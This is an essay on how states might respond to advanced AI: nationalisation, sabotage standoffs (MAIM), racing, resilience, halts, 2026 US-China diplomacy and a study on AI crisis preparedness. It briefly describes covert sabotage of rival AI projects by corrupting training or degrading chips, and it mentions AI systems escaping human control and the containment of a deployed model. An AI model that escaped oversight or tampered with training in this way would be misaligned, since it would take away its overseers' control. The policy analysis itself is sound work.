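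Governments may not need to control AI as tightly as nuclear weapons. Bombers depend on electricity and jet engines, but Washington never had to take over the power industry because it could keep the last few steps of making a bomber secret. Governments might likewise not have to take over AI companies if general models are only one ingredient in military systems. The Pentagon already combines commercial models with classified data in Maven. This arrangement would be harder to sustain if a single model could design new weapons by itself, because the government would then have to keep the model secret.

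A takeover might also come too late. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only 4 to 7 months, so seizing one American company would gain little time unless the government also controlled the chips its competitors need. The June ban lasted less than three weeks, and the government then went back to being a customer and tester.

### Will rivals threaten sabotage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government project of the kind Aschenbrenner expects would provoke an attack. Suppose the United States gathered its best researchers and chips at a site in the desert. China could see the site from orbit and would fear that the Americans might build and control a superintelligence, or that they might lose control of it. Either outcome could threaten China's survival, so Beijing would have good reason to disable the project first. Washington would have the same reason to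 disable a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already exists without any treaty.

An attacker could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training or make the chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could openly hack the data centre or its power plant and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centre would help little, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage.

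Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep such a standoff from turning into a war by making clear how each would respond, building large data centres far from cities and letting inspectors confirm which sites run only ordinary services. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody can verify that a rival has stopped.

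MAIM works only if a rival notices the dangerous project in time, disables it for long enough to matter and accepts the risk of retaliation. If the rival has a 60% chance of noticing in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the project has a 58% chance of surviving. A leader who believes that the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone else might accept those odds. Noticing may be the hardest part, because automated AI research looks much like ordinary software work from outside a data centre.

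Secrecy makes sabotage easier but weakens it as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug will repair the damage and carry on. To deter anyone, a state has to reveal that it can sabotage a project, and the target may then find and fix the weakness. Secrecy also makes sabotage harder for the target to deter. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation work poorly against attacks that the victim can't trace. He also describes other ways to prevent an attack, including protecting AI facilities better and reassuring the rival by sharing information or technology.

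Past cases give limited support to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hacking a data centre is a smaller step than bombing a nuclear site, so states may be more willing to try it, but the damage may also be easier to repair.

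### Will success make armed forces want more?

Advocates of a halt to superintelligence research expect success with AI to make armed forces want more of it. If a rival catches up, those forces will want their lead back. Even armed robots can look humane to the side that owns them. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%, which gives other countries a reason to want them too. A country that has fallen behind has more reason to want limits, but only if its intelligence services can tell how far behind it is.

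A disaster might not change this. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt, argues that any disaster people survive will probably involve AI much weaker than superintelligence. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, developers could reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The essay gives two examples of governments failing to draw the obvious lesson from a shock. COVID-19 killed millions, and researchers still debate whether it came from a laboratory, yet work on making viruses more dangerous was continuing largely unrestricted in August 2025. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to.

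Shocks have sometimes led rivals to accept limits. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. But their diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the leaders already had a proposal when they wanted one. This supports the essay's main point, that a shock mostly helps people who have prepared for it.

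### Will they respond too slowly?

Danzig worries more that the Pentagon will do too little. In the ChinaTalk interview he says that it "doesn't need a wake-up call about AI" but has to "get out of bed". The first side to get a new hacking model has a large but brief advantage. It can repair its own systems before others attack them, or plant hidden access in an enemy's systems to deter an attack, but a department that takes two years to act gets neither benefit.

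Danzig gives several reasons for the delay. Few senior officials know much about AI. Officers spend two or three years at Cyber Command and then return to their usual careers, so the command struggles to build up its own experts. The army, navy and air force each favour their own kind of warfare when they divide money and promotions. They also have no domestic competitors to push them to change, whereas a slow company may go bankrupt. He therefore thinks change needs determined civilian leaders working with open-minded officers.

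Waiting for something better can also become an excuse for inaction. In the 1990s Danzig pressed the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some officers wanted to wait for a single vaccine against every biological threat. He hears the same reasoning from people who say that AGI will soon change everything. Teddy Collins, who helped write President Biden's national security memorandum on AI and took part in the interview, saw the opposite problem in officials who told him that AI would be very important, then described one process it might speed up by 30% within 18 months. Danzig sees both attitudes as part of the same failure to adapt.

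The events of 2026 partly contradict him. The NSA and Transportation Command both adopted new AI tools quickly, while CISA still lacked Mythos Preview in April and repairs to open-source software fell behind. The American government seems to adopt AI faster to support operations already under way than to prevent attacks.

### Is AI an ordinary technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that states face an emergency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. A new model can appear overnight, but hospitals, factories and armies have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from it, and they adopt AI most cautiously where mistakes could kill people. This gives governments time to learn from accidents and adjust the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also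 think people will keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents whoever causes them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations because that would concentrate power, make society dependent on a handful of companies, and leave everyone else unprepared if a restricted model leaked.

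The cyber evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy better than their timetable. The Five Eyes agencies also recommended basic defences, and open-weight models soon reproduced many of the abilities that Anthropic had restricted. But slow adoption gives little protection against attackers, who can break into a hospital without the organisational changes the hospital would need to adopt AI itself. It adds to the danger when defenders take years to adapt and attackers take months. Danzig agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI won't transform everything on the day AGI arrives, and he calls its progress "spiky". But he expects changes as large as Europe's shift from feudalism to capitalism, perhaps in less than a decade.

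### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

In her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments don't know what their rivals' AI can do. They have to guess, and a wrong guess could start a war over a capability that doesn't exist. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because it would shorten this period and give states a shared understanding of the risks. AGI might then help governments predict one another's behaviour. She does not think war is inevitable in the meantime, since states have ways to manage the uncertainty.

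Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences will get worse as their models become more capable. He also warns that in a fast or slow race, a state that fears for its nuclear weapons may attack first.

Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and classified systems shows that a vague account of a real capability can cause alarm, which supports Kreps's diagnosis. Her remedy is less convincing, because racing does not automatically make anyone more open. American officials plan to keep secret how they measure new models' hacking ability, and the Chinese military says little about its AI. Published government tests such as AISI's reduce guesswork without requiring anyone to build AGI sooner.

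### What would push a government one way or another?

A state's response depends largely on whether its officials fear AI development itself or a particular rival. Officials who think any developer could lose control of its AI have a reason to restrain their own companies too, but those who mainly fear China see restraint at home as conceding to it.

Officials also have to decide what today's systems imply about later ones. Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks and colleagues, expects governments to look at current AI and prepare for superintelligence. But the threshold in the American executive order covers only hacking, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about current capabilities.

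Officials who want to restrain AI still need a workable way to do it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that traditional arms control fits AI badly because civilian and military AI are often the same product. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a country's most valuable commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, perhaps through separate hardware or hidden markers in the software. Companies might join to avoid losing access to large markets. Current practice is far from this, since Maven runs on commercial models.

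| Response | What officials would mainly fear | Must they look beyond today's AI? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | A rival, or companies that hold too much power | Yes | Legal powers, secure sites and willing researchers |
| Threaten sabotage | A rival's project, whether it succeeds or escapes control | Yes | Spies, cyberweapons and agreed limits |
| Adopt and race | A rival's lead | No | Money, chips and contracts |
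| Build resilience | Attacks and accidents | No | Repairs to thousands of separate systems |
| Halt development | AI that nobody can control | Yes | An agreement that other states can verify |

Racing requires the least change from a defence ministry, which already treats rivals as threats and signs contracts. Resilience doesn't require anyone to believe in superintelligence either, but much of the work falls to companies, hospitals and local authorities that the ministry doesn't run.

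### What governments have done since September 2026

The Associated Press (AP) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September. Six days later, leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the AP said covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes the accord as voluntary, so the companies would in effect regulate themselves.

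President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and says "super intelligence" instead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An American official who says "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI, including a chatbot.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, oversees all the American intelligence agencies. The force's other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not do AI research and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the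 report is due around 1 February 2027.

A body of this kind falls far short of Aschenbrenner's government project, though his forecast could still come true by 2028. It gives Clayton, an intelligence chief, a leading role in AI policy, but his public remarks suggest he is more worried about losing the race than about the technology. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*.

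The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Their presidents ended a two-day summit in Washington in September without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments then published almost identical statements promising a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the American text used the term "SI" and the Chinese text used "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

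In a speech that month, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also cautioned that the two countries' interests would not always align, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

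Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a machine's target every 72 seconds is involved in the decision, but it is unclear whether that would be enough to satisfy the understanding.

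Neither government can use the incident channel to warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, a problem that the Medicare case exposed in Australia. A government may also refuse to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, the channel helps counter the logic of MAIM, because a state that can ask about a suspicious event has less need to guess.

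None of this has slowed development, and Trump does not want it to. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch "some bad elements". Others want much more restraint. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that people would struggle to control a system a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

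The public record so far best fits the prediction that states will race for AI, though there have also been voluntary safeguards and some diplomacy. The record offers little evidence about sabotage, which states would try to keep secret.

### Could a government handle an AI emergency?

A warning from Beijing would help Washington only if somebody there could act on it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a pilot study to test a method for working out what governments would need in an AI crisis. They object to planning only for the most likely danger. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. The researchers instead assume that an emergency has begun and ask who would detect it, who would take charge and what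 legal powers those people would need.

The team collected 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. Within each group, they varied the scenarios by three either-or features, such as whether the harm was intended, so that the set would not focus too heavily on one familiar threat. An earlier American list had made that mistake, with 12 of its 15 scenarios about terrorism.

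They also listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability apply?
- Could a government use it in time without preparing specially?
- Is it necessary?

The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and harm to others from 1 to 3. A capability counts as "no-regret" in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for harm. Planners can then rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they are no-regret. A government with different priorities can apply a stricter rule to the same ratings.

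The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that all but one of them would need preparation. Governments could sometimes use existing institutions against cyber and biological attacks, but were much less ready for loss of control or a seizure of power. This fits the quick official response to Mythos Preview.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. A government with an independent 90% chance of making each one work would have a 28% chance of making all 12 work. A government that prepared half of them might be hardly better off than one that prepared none.

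The best choice also depended on the goal. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, because they help in many kinds of crisis. But when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use.

These results are preliminary, and Mengesha and colleagues call their data "underpowered". The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, and nobody rated a capability more than twice. The remaining 52 capabilities might be easier to improvise. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they don't measure how ready any particular country is.

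The team recommends two inexpensive steps that don't depend on the exact scores. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether its staff know whom to call at the leading developers and in allied governments. The study cites research by the British think tank Chatham House, which found that officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyber attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, when they already needed them.
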